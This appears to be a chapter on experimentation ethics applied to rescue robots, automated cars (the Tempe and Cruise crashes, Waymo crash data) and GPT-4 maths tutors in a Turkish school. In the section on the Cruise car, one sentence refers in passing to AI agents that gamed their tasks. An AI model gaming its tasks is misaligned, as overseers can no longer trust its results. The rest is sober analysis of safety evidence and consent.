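Search-and-rescue robots enter buildings after earthquakes, gas leaks and nuclear accidents to map the damage, look for victims and sometimes bring people out. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, applied all sixteen conditions to such robots, continuing work she had published with Francesco Amigoni in 2018. The case is difficult because the victims, who have the most to gain from the robot, are often the least able to consent to its use.

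The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident illustrates the possible benefit. Pratt (2013), in *Robot to the rescue*, describes how workers entered the dark reactor buildings the day after the tsunami to vent hydrogen by hand, but had to turn back when they reached their emergency radiation limits. The vents stayed closed, and hydrogen built up and fuelled explosions. A robot that could open a vent might have prevented some of this.

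Experience with these robots is limited, especially with autonomous ones. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, whereas a camera on a pole reached 2 metres. Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, reports that the robots found many sets of remains but no survivors, and that people steered every robot remotely. Robohub's *The future of rescue robotics* summarises a survey of research from 2014 to 2018, which found that disaster teams still made limited use of the most advanced robots.

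### Testing without a theory

Schiaffonati imagines a building after a gas leak. A team of robots has to explore it and give the rescuers a map showing where the victims are. One possible team can sense and communicate over long distances but is very slow. The other is faster but can sense and communicate only over short distances. She argues that nobody can say beforehand which team will do better, because no framework exists for predicting this.

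Which of two robots searches faster can depend on the building, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. In an open hall, a robot that sees *r* metres to each side and moves at *v* metres per second covers about 2*rv* square metres per second. A slow robot with a range of 20 metres and a speed of 0.25 metres per second covers 10, and a fast one with a range of 4 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second covers 8. In a corridor 3 metres wide, the walls limit how far both can see to the side, so the slow robot covers 0.75 and the fast one 3. Someone with a floor plan could do this calculation in advance, but an explosion may have made the plan useless, and the formula ignores smoke, lost radio contact and robots that get stuck.

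Amigoni and Schiaffonati, in *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, call a test of this kind an explorative experiment. It tests an artefact, such as a robot, without a theory that predicts the outcome, and aims to improve the artefact step by step and find its limits. The designer is often also the experimenter. Experimenters exercise some of their control over the experiment only after the robot is in its environment.

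Tests of search-and-rescue robots and clinical trials of painkillers both have practical aims, but researchers choose a trial's dose, patients and comparison group before it starts. Roboticists can't fix the conditions in a damaged building in the same way. Schiaffonati describes a robot that must get past obstacles its designers did not model. If some of the obstacles are round, the robot's behaviour is almost impossible to predict, because it may misjudge an obstacle, steer badly around it or fail to carry out a planned movement. The designers find out which of these errors matter by watching the robot, and then correct it.

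This is a partial answer to Kroes, who denied that introducing a technology into society is an experiment in the scientific sense. Amigoni and Schiaffonati accept his point about the loss of control and widen the concept of an experiment to include such introductions. But when control comes after deployment, some errors happen while people are in the building. Their protection then depends on monitoring (condition 2), the ability to stop (condition 3) and which buildings the designers choose first (condition 5).

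### How the conditions apply

Most of Schiaffonati's measures against harm are simple. Designers should learn what they can in laboratories and other controlled environments before sending a robot into a disaster. A human operator should monitor the robot constantly, and it should have a large red stop button. Soft outer materials would help limit the risk to victims. The robots could begin in small buildings without victims, then move on to larger areas with victims under different conditions. Designers should also avoid settling on one type of robot too early, because a team committed to wheels may find that a flying robot would work better, and switching is very expensive.

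The step from an empty building to an occupied one is larger than this sequence suggests. Tests in an empty building show whether the robot can find its way, but not what it does when an injured person grabs it. Exercises can fill part of this gap. Larochelle, Kruijff and van Diggelen (2013), in *Usage of Autonomy Features in USAR Human-Robot Teams*, report a realistic simulation at a firefighting training site, where firefighters at a remote command post worked with a semi-autonomous ground robot and a remote-controlled flying one. In such an exercise, the victims can be played by volunteers, who can consent and stop the exercise. Scaling up should also consider how much the robot touches people. A robot that only draws a map poses little risk to a victim, but Saputra and Kormushev, in *ResQbot*, built a prototype for extracting casualties, and moving an injured person can make the injury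 worse.

Constant monitoring may conflict with a fast search. In the gas-leak example, the fast team's short communication range could prevent the operator from seeing or stopping a robot at the far end of the building. Conditions 2 and 3 might therefore favour the slow team even where the fast one would find victims sooner. Human control can also make things worse. Laursen reports in *Robot to Human* that a driver at Fukushima refused to use a ground robot's autonomous navigation and got the robot tangled in its own network cable.

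Schiaffonati changes two of van de Poel's conditions as she applies them. Condition 7 protects a society's ability to cope with surprises, but she applies it to individuals and observes that trained operators cope better than injured victims. Her observation is true but belongs under condition 14, which protects vulnerable people. The original condition 7 instead raises the question of whether a fire brigade that relies on robots will still have enough people who can search without them. For condition 8, she wants the benefits to society to compensate for the risks, which brings back the weighing of risks and benefits that van de Poel deliberately left out.

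The conditions on autonomy and justice are harder to meet. Schiaffonati accepts that informed consent is impossible in an emergency and suggests that robots carry lights and make sounds so that victims notice them. Approval by a democratically legitimised body (condition 11) might be easier to obtain than each person's consent. Former victims could help plan the experiments, since current victims can't. A conscious victim should always be able to ask the robot not to carry her. For unavoidable harm, Schiaffonati suggests financial compensation, similar to insurance.

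Schiaffonati calls condition 14 critical because the victims are particularly vulnerable and are also the people the robots exist to help. Van de Poel's wording allows for this, since vulnerable people may take part if they particularly profit. Fair distribution (condition 15) is harder to settle. Schiaffonati mentions a robot that decides the order in which it reports victims to the rescuers, and gives detecting the most victims in the shortest time as a possible task. A robot that does this well may search an open floor with five people before a blocked room with one, so people who are hard to reach will tend to come last. Human rescuers also have to set priorities, but they can explain and defend them, whereas the engineer who writes a robot's target may set its priorities without realising it.

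### Consent from a trapped victim

Lights and sounds let a victim know that a robot is there, but not what it might do to her, and they don't give her a choice. A pedestrian near an automated car hasn't agreed to take part in the experiment either, but the victim may need the robot to survive.

The right to refuse doesn't help an unconscious victim, and it may not help a conscious one much. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (2016) describes a mock building fire in which people followed a guide robot even after it had proved unreliable and, in some cases, after they had heard that it had broken down. R&D World reports that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two waited with it for instructions, and three left by the marked emergency exit. This was one small study, and none of the participants was trapped under rubble. Still, it suggests that a victim who doesn't object may simply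 be trusting the robot.

Medicine has rules for research on patients who cannot consent in an emergency. Under the 2013 Helsinki Declaration, researchers may include an unconscious patient without consent if the condition that prevents consent is a necessary characteristic of the group they study, no legal representative is available and the research cannot wait. An ethics committee must have approved the reasons in advance, and the researchers must seek consent to remain in the study as soon as possible. The United States Food and Drug Administration has had a more detailed rule since 1996. The patient's life must be in danger, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patient must stand to benefit directly. Researchers must also consult the communities the patients will come from, publicise the study before and after, and set up an independent committee to monitor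 the data.

Most of these requirements carry over to rescue robots, and together they offer much more protection than lights and sounds:

- An experimental robot could take the place of human rescuers only where they cannot go, or cannot go in time. The deep rubble in New York and the reactor buildings at Fukushima would qualify, but a building that a fire crew can safely enter would not.
- The robot would have to be there to help the people inside, and not just to collect data for the next model.
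- A fire service could consult the residents and workers around a chemical plant years before any accident.
- Survivors would learn afterwards that an experimental robot had taken part, and could decide what happens to recordings of them. Schiaffonati says that privacy needs new solutions here because consent is impossible during the emergency, but that is no reason not to ask later.

The comparison with medicine has limits. A hospital can predict roughly where next year's cardiac patients will come from, but an earthquake may strike a town whose residents nobody has consulted. A drug trial also includes many similar patients, so researchers can tell whether the treatment works. A single rescue provides less evidence about a robot because every collapsed building is different.

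Delay can also do harm. *Why It is Unethical NOT to Use Robots for Disasters*, from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), calls for machines that can reach places human inspectors can't reach quickly or safely enough. The harm from delay is a good reason to obtain approval before a disaster, since nobody will have time for it afterwards, but it doesn't justify doing without approval.

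### Stopping in mid-rescue

A stop button works well for a factory robot, which is usually safe when it stands still. But suppose a rescue robot has dragged an unconscious man halfway down a corridor that is filling with gas, and the operator sees that it is gripping his shoulder too hard. If she presses the stop button, the grip may stop tightening, but the man stays in the gas. He could even be worse off than if the robot had never come, because a human crew might have reached him in his room.

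Condition 3 requires that those in charge can adapt *or* stop the experiment, which leaves room for better responses than a plain halt. Designers would need to work out a safe way to end each stage of a rescue:

| Stage | Possible result of a plain halt | Safer way to end |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The robot blocks a doorway | Move aside and send the unfinished map |
| Lifting a victim | The victim hangs in an unstable position | Lower the victim, then let go |
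| Carrying a victim | The victim stays in the danger zone | Continue under human control to a safer place |

The last row also applies to a conscious victim who asks the robot to put her down. She has the right to refuse, but the robot may need to carry her another few metres to put her down safely.

A human crew can serve as a fallback, as the standard treatment does in a drug trial, only if it is close enough to take over. Moving a victim therefore needs a stricter test than searching for one. The robot should start moving a victim only if people could finish the job or if leaving the victim in place is clearly more dangerous.

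The operator may have to let a flawed robot finish carrying someone, but the rescue service can still withdraw it the same evening. The difficulty of stopping a robot mid-rescue therefore does not justify continuing the trial.

### Designers as judges

In the natural sciences, experimenters are ideally independent of what they study, so that their hopes don't influence the result. Robot designers often test their own machines because the machines are complex and hard to predict, and the designers are probably the quickest to recognise a fault. But they also choose what counts as success. One measure Schiaffonati gives as an example compares the number of victims the robots locate in a given time with the actual number of victims. A robot could score perfectly on this measure even if it knocked debris onto a victim.

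Failures may also go unreported. Amigoni and Schiaffonati examined 11 papers that won awards at two large robotics conferences between 2010 and 2015 and found that most described only the final, successful tests in detail. They add that explorative experiments are hard to repeat, which could lead to over-optimistic interpretations of the results. The sample is small and not specifically about rescue, but selective reporting would do more damage in a disaster, where another team might repeat an unreported failure with a victim in the building. When van de Poel adapted the medical codes to technology, he dropped the duties to register studies and publish results, but rescue robots are a good reason to restore both.

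Competitions provide some outside judgement. In the RoboCup Rescue league, teams can compare their robots with other teams' robots and get feedback from outside experts and end-users, according to *16 Years* (2016). Failures are also harder to hide at a public event. Ackerman and Guizzo reported in *DARPA Robotics Challenge* that only one of the top-scoring robots neither fell nor needed a restart at the 2015 finals of a disaster-robot contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency.

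Condition 9 requires a clear distribution of responsibilities, which Schiaffonati takes to mean a sharp distinction between trained experimenters and their subjects. That still allows the designers to evaluate their own robot. But the condition covers running, evaluating and stopping the experiment as separate tasks, so a project can let the designers operate the robot and have someone else decide whether it is ready for an occupied building. The fire service or an independent committee, like those that monitor emergency drug trials, could make that decision.

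## Automated cars on public roads

Companies that develop automated cars test them on ordinary streets, among people who have not agreed to take part and often don't know that a test is under way. Passengers in a driverless taxi at least choose to get in, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers are bystanders who neither run nor use the system. In the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at UC Berkeley, says of California that "we are taking on a lot of that trial and error".

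The cars differ in their level of automation, which is how much of the driving the system controls without human oversight. Accidents have happened at different levels, including one in Tempe, Arizona, in a car with a human supervisor at the wheel, and one in San Francisco, in a car with no driver.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A test car that Uber had built from a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*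 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, with several changes | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
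| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

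Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the safety driver time to react, but the system did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road, but only if this would prevent the collision rather than just soften it. The system also limited how quickly braking could increase. A rough calculation from both limits suggests that the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres away when it first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, so it could have stopped within these limits if it had predicted her path correctly then.

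Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had set both to switch off whenever its own system was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

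The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting. It named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. People who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, so a more reliable system is harder to supervise. This driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. A camera filmed her, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

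In van de Poel's terms, the main cause was lack of due care. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers reported that they occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing mid-block. Uber therefore had good reason to expect that someone would cross there, even though nobody could have predicted this particular crash.

### A fallback manoeuvre in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it had detected a person but misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision. It then started to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her about 6 metres and severely injuring her.

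Pulling over is a fallback when something goes wrong. After a bump from the side, a car is usually safer at the kerb, because staying in a traffic lane may cause another collision. But the Cruise car pulled over with a person underneath it. "After a side impact, leave the lane" is a good rule only if nobody is under the car, a condition so obvious that a designer thinking about ordinary side impacts might never write it down. A human driver who knew that she had just hit someone would not need to be told this.

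The Cruise car pursued an approved goal by approved means, unlike the AI agents that gamed their tasks. It misjudged what had happened and caused a second injury by acting, whereas the Uber system had failed to act on a danger. Simply stopping would have been safer here, although a rescue robot that simply stops can leave a victim in the gas. Condition 3, on adapting or stopping the experiment, therefore requires a rule for when the system may be wrong about its situation. For instance, after possible contact with a person, the car could stay where it is until a human has checked underneath, even if it blocks the street.

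Calling this epistemic ignorance would be too generous, because developers had official notice that a pedestrian could be under an automated car after a collision. The sequence of events was unusual, but the NTSB's report on Tempe, published four years earlier, states that the impact pushed Herzberg under the car, which carried her along. She came to rest 23 metres from the point of impact.

### What Cruise told regulators

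Cruise briefed regulators and city officials the next day. It later commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In its account of that review, Cruise says its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with making sure journalists knew that their car had not caused the original accident.

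Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Cruise did describe the dragging in a later report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at the meeting on the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent deserves some caution because, as Smith points out, the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

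The omission matters for condition 2, on monitoring, whether or not it was intentional. The authority had to decide whether the other Cruise cars could keep driving, and the most important fact for that decision was that a car had moved with a person underneath it. A regulator that depends on a company's oral summary can miss such a fact even when the company has it on video. The permit could require the operator to hand over the complete recording and a written timeline after a serious injury, before its cars drive again.

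### How many miles count as evidence

Condition 1 allows road tests only to learn what developers cannot reasonably learn another way. Developers can find common faults quickly by testing on public roads, but they learn little about deaths, because deaths are rare per mile even with human drivers.

Suppose each mile carries the same small, independent probability *p* of a fatal crash. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*np*). The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which the probability of *n* miles without a fatal crash would be only 5%. Setting e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

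In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used this kind of reasoning to ask how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by 0.0000000109, the benchmark rate per mile, gives roughly 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

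Even then, the result would show only that the cars were probably no worse than the benchmark. Even a car twice as safe as the benchmark would have only a 22% chance of completing the distance without a death, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

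The bound also assumes that the system, its surroundings and its pattern of driving stay the same, according to Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A car's record on dry streets in Phoenix therefore does not establish its safety in snow. The calculation counts only crash-free miles as evidence, leaving out simulations, track tests and near misses.

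So the statistics support some road testing, because nobody can establish a low death rate in a laboratory, but not road testing to learn things that could be learned on a track. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, later recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course, using a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, to test Volvo's braking system. The same set-up would probably have exposed the fault in Uber's software, so Uber's road testing did not meet condition 1 for that fault.

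### Crash data from driverless services

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, now runs driverless taxis in more than ten US cities. On 24 September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June. Compared with its estimate for human drivers, it counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These figures cover five cities, and Waymo calculated them itself.

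The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo's miles were not free of deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The Dallas crash happened in August 2026, after Waymo's count ended. If the other two deaths fall within the count, the 95% upper bound is about 6.3/*n*, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice RAND's benchmark. If both deaths are left out because the Waymo didn't cause them, the human figure must also leave out deaths that drivers did not cause. The benchmark is also a national average, while Waymo's cars drive mostly in cities. There are not yet enough miles to tell whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

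The evidence on injuries is much better, and some of it is independent. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* presents a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent overall. But the comparison is based on 64 driverless crashes in total, and the data end in December 2024, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes.

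Comparing the crash rates of automated and human drivers takes some judgement, because companies must report bumps that an ordinary motorist would never mention to the police. Researchers in an IIHS study read 736 crash reports and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, because other companies don't have to publish theirs. A good result for Waymo is therefore not evidence that its competitors' cars are safe. It also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo's cars drive, which Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped urban roads.

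Raw crash counts can make automated cars seem more dangerous than they are. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. The Los Angeles Times points out that Waymo put more cars on the road over that period, that more than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and that the Waymo was standing still in 82 of them. Without the mileage, nobody can tell from these counts whether the cars became safer or more dangerous.

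### When the experiment ends

By van de Poel's definition, the experiment ends once people have enough operational experience to judge the technology. The crash data suggest that this happens at different times for different effects and places. Waymo's service in Phoenix is hardly experimental any more for ordinary injury crashes, but it still is for deaths and for the effects on a city where most cars are driverless. A company also has little relevant experience when it begins its first winter in a snowy city, however many miles its cars have driven elsewhere.

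Some companies expand in a way that fits this view. Waymo announced in July 2026 that its driverless service in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would at first carry only employees. Tesla recently extended its evening service in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said it did not run later because the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. That work also matters for pedestrians in dark clothes. Both are examples of scaling up (condition 5), but limiting the passengers to employees does not protect bystanders, who are exposed to the cars from the first day.

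A software update can itself be a small experiment with an uncertain result. US investigators documented Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Waymo recalled the software and finished updating its fleet in November 2025. But Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA has opened a new inquiry because most of the known incidents happened after the update. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

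Under a strict reading of the rule of three, *n* would return to zero after every software update. Waymo's published total rose from over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 to over 270 million at the end of June, which implies about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, a new version would need more than 16 months without a death to reach RAND's figure. If Waymo updates its software more often than that, each version will be replaced before it has driven enough miles to establish the bound.

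Changes in the rate of more frequent harms can be detected quickly. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on the same roads, compared with about 0.7 for its own cars. In a week of driving, the fleet would have two or three injury crashes at its usual rate and about fifteen at the human rate. A general deterioration after an update would therefore be visible within weeks, but a fault that appears only beside a stopped school bus would be missed because it hardly affects the total.

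It seems most reasonable, then, to treat an updated car as experimental again for the behaviour the update changes and for harms too rare to show up quickly. The company can test that behaviour on a track and then install the update in part of the fleet. Using fewer cars limits how many people a new fault can hurt, but it also means the fault takes longer to find. A tenth of the fleet needs ten weeks to collect the evidence that the whole fleet would collect in one.

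### Consent from people in the street

Condition 11 lets a public authority approve a road test on behalf of bystanders, so no single pedestrian can veto it. States already license learner drivers without asking everyone those drivers may meet on the road.

In Tempe, however, there was almost no approval process. Arizona's governor had allowed automated driving by executive order in 2015, but developers did not have to apply for permission to test, and nobody had examined Uber's plan on the public's behalf. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors in the crash. It recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive safety drivers, and have a group of experts evaluate it before issuing a permit. The state would then make a legitimate decision based on a competent review.

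Pedestrians cannot opt out of a test on their own street, but a public authority can also partly make up for this missing right to withdraw (condition 13) by ending the test for everyone. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after one of its cars injured a pedestrian. Residents would have something closer to a right to withdraw if their complaints about near misses could also trigger a review.

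An authority arguably cannot consent to a bodily risk on another person's behalf, but requiring each person's consent would also keep learner drivers off the road. It is harder to dismiss the more modest objection that approval makes the test permissible without cancelling what the company owes to each person exposed. Herzberg had no home address, according to the local fire department, so she could not have avoided the test by staying indoors. People who live or walk on the street are more exposed to the cars than most and are probably less likely to ride in them, which is a problem under condition 15, on the fair distribution of hazards and benefits.

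The modest version also makes condition 16 more demanding. Nobody can reverse a death, so compensation has to be available without a long dispute over fault. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, so a victim's family cannot rely on what may be the best account of the crash. A permit could require the company to compensate injured bystanders even if they cannot prove negligence.

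Others think consent is moot if automated cars lower the overall risk. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the human record. Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and they are safer if a driverless car replaces a more dangerous one. By Waymo's figures, pedestrians gain even more than road users in general, so this argument meets condition 15 fairly well.

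Comparing automated cars with human drivers has a weakness, because the evidence arrives only after the experiment has begun. In March 2018, nobody could have shown that Uber's test car was safer than a human driver, and the design faults that the NTSB found make it doubtful that it was. A lower risk can justify continuing an experiment, but not starting one before anybody has measured the risk. Streetsblog USA (2026) also considers the human driver far too low a standard. An average can also hide a danger to a particular group. A fleet that prevents hundreds of injuries may still pass school buses illegally, and condition 15 requires someone to assess the risk to schoolchildren separately. Anyone a car injures has the same claim to compensation under condition 16, however good the fleet's average is.

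Condition 11 still matters after the data are collected, because someone other than the company has to decide whether the risk is low enough. At present, outsiders can calculate a driverless crash rate for only one company, and only because that company chooses to publish its mileage. States could make publishing mileage a condition of every permit, so that others can check the safety record a company relies on.

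## AI tutors in schools

A school knows the name of every pupil in an experiment, so researchers can ask for consent in a way they can't on a city street. Other conditions are harder to meet because pupils are children, have to attend, and usually get the same tools as the rest of their class. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) turns the sixteen conditions into procedures for researchers and ethics committees. Van de Poel co-wrote the paper, which first appeared online in November 2024.

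The ethical conditions for these experiments are based on the claim that AI's goal-directed action makes its effects less predictable, whereas ethics committees generally assume that researchers can anticipate the social consequences of what they test. A study that measures only grades can easily miss side effects. For example, an AI tool may help pupils put off their work, or individual assignments may leave less time for group work and contact with classmates.

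### Six levels and four procedures

Dekker and colleagues sort AI tools by level of automation, using a scale that the education researcher Inge Molenaar adapted from the car industry. They do this because a committee that examined every spelling program as thoroughly as a fully automatic tutor would discourage useful research.

At level 1, the teacher works without automation. At level 2, the software gives her information, such as a list of the pupils who got question 4 wrong, but she keeps full control. At level 3, she gives up part of that control, perhaps by letting the software choose each pupil's next exercise while she follows the results. From level 4 on, she sometimes hands over the oversight too, so pupils work with the system while no one checks what it tells them. Level 5 extends this to more of the lesson, and at level 6 the system controls every task. Some educational games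 are already imperfect versions of level 6, though they don't achieve what a school curriculum requires. Dekker and colleagues doubt that full automation should be the goal in education, although it often is for cars.

The first procedure, gradual testing, resembles the stages of a drug trial. Researchers consult the people affected, try a prototype in a small controlled setting (stage I), run a field experiment (stage II), and then repeat it with a representative sample (stage III). This procedure covers most of the conditions on avoiding harm.

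The second procedure is detecting risks and side effects. Pupils and teachers need an easy way to report problems, preferably within the tool. From level 4 on, researchers also have to actively ask about problems, with additional consent, because they take over the oversight the teacher has given up. They should also look for dependence on the tool, which studies rarely measure.

The third procedure, explainability and severity, requires researchers to explain how the tool is supposed to improve learning and to register their hypothesis, responsibilities and stopping rules before they collect data. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. Scores on exercises that pupils solve with a chatbot are not a severe test of learning, since a pupil who copies correct answers will also score well. The procedure makes condition 8 more demanding, because a vague expectation of benefit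 is no longer enough.

The fourth procedure, democratic oversight, gives each experiment an advisory council with at least one member from each group of subjects, such as pupils and teachers. Riskier experiments go to a public committee of experts and representatives. This follows the example of biosafety oversight in the United States, where local committees can refer high-risk proposals to a national body that holds public hearings. A public committee could have the expertise and the mandate that condition 11 calls for. But someone would have to set it up, whereas existing ethics committees could apply the other three procedures.

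| Procedure | Level 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual testing in three stages | Recommended | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Detection of risks and side effects | Data and privacy plans, monitoring, easy reporting of problems | Same as level 2 | Researchers also ask about problems, with additional consent | Same as levels 4 and 5 |
| Explainability and severity | Registered hypothesis, mechanism and responsibilities | Same | Same | Same |
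| Democratic oversight | Ethics committee and advisory council | Either body can refer the case to a public committee | Same as level 3 | A public committee must decide |

### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

A year before the procedures appeared, an experiment had tested the kind of tool they cover. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey access to mathematics tutors based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

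The trial took place in the autumn of 2023 in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics curriculum. A teacher first reviewed a topic on the board. The pupils then practised on exercises and finally took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem resembled one of the exercises.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. The second also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, whose instructions contained the exercise and told the model to help solve it. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and window with longer instructions. These contained the correct solution and common mistakes, both supplied by teachers, and told the model to give hints without revealing the answer.

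The table gives the control group's average scores and the scores that the estimated effects imply for the other two groups.

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% relative to the control group, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same. The standard errors are fairly large, implying a true loss of between 3% and 30% from GPT Base and an effect of between a 9% loss and a 7% gain from GPT Tutor. The exam also came straight after practice, so it did not measure what pupils remembered a month later.

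GPT Base's wrong answers do not seem to explain the loss. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 exercises ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered practice scores, but the researchers found no evidence that its errors of reasoning carried over to the matching exam problems. Simple arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as errors of reasoning, although pupils who were following the solution should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Many pupils seem to have copied the answer and skipped the thinking the exercise was meant to train.

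### What an ethics committee could have known

Under the proposed procedures, a committee would first have to decide the trial's level of automation. The teacher was in the room, had taught the topic and could see who was working. But she and a staff member were watching for students using other websites and applications, and nobody checked each reply from the chatbot. The trial therefore seems to belong at level 4, though someone could argue for level 3. This debatable judgement matters because a prototype trial would have been compulsory at level 4 but only advisable at level 3.

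A committee could have foreseen the kind of harm that might occur. The researchers designed GPT Tutor to prevent wrong feedback and ready-made answers, so they knew that GPT Base might produce both. They could also have measured GPT Base's error rate without involving pupils, since the later test only required asking the model 570 questions. Under condition 1, the committee could therefore have asked for this test first and then insisted that pupils be told how often the tool was wrong.

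The size of the loss was not foreseeable, and a small prototype trial probably would not have revealed it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two averages at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 15.7 × (*σ*/*δ*)² pupils in each group, where *σ* is the standard deviation. Exam scores in the control group had a standard deviation of 0.277, and the loss was 0.054, so a trial would have needed about 410 pupils per group. With two classes of 25 in each group, the chance of detecting the loss would have been about one in six, so a finding of no significant harm would have been falsely reassuring. These figures assume one exam per pupil and individual assignment. Assigning whole classes lowers the chance of detection, and adjusting for earlier grades raises it.

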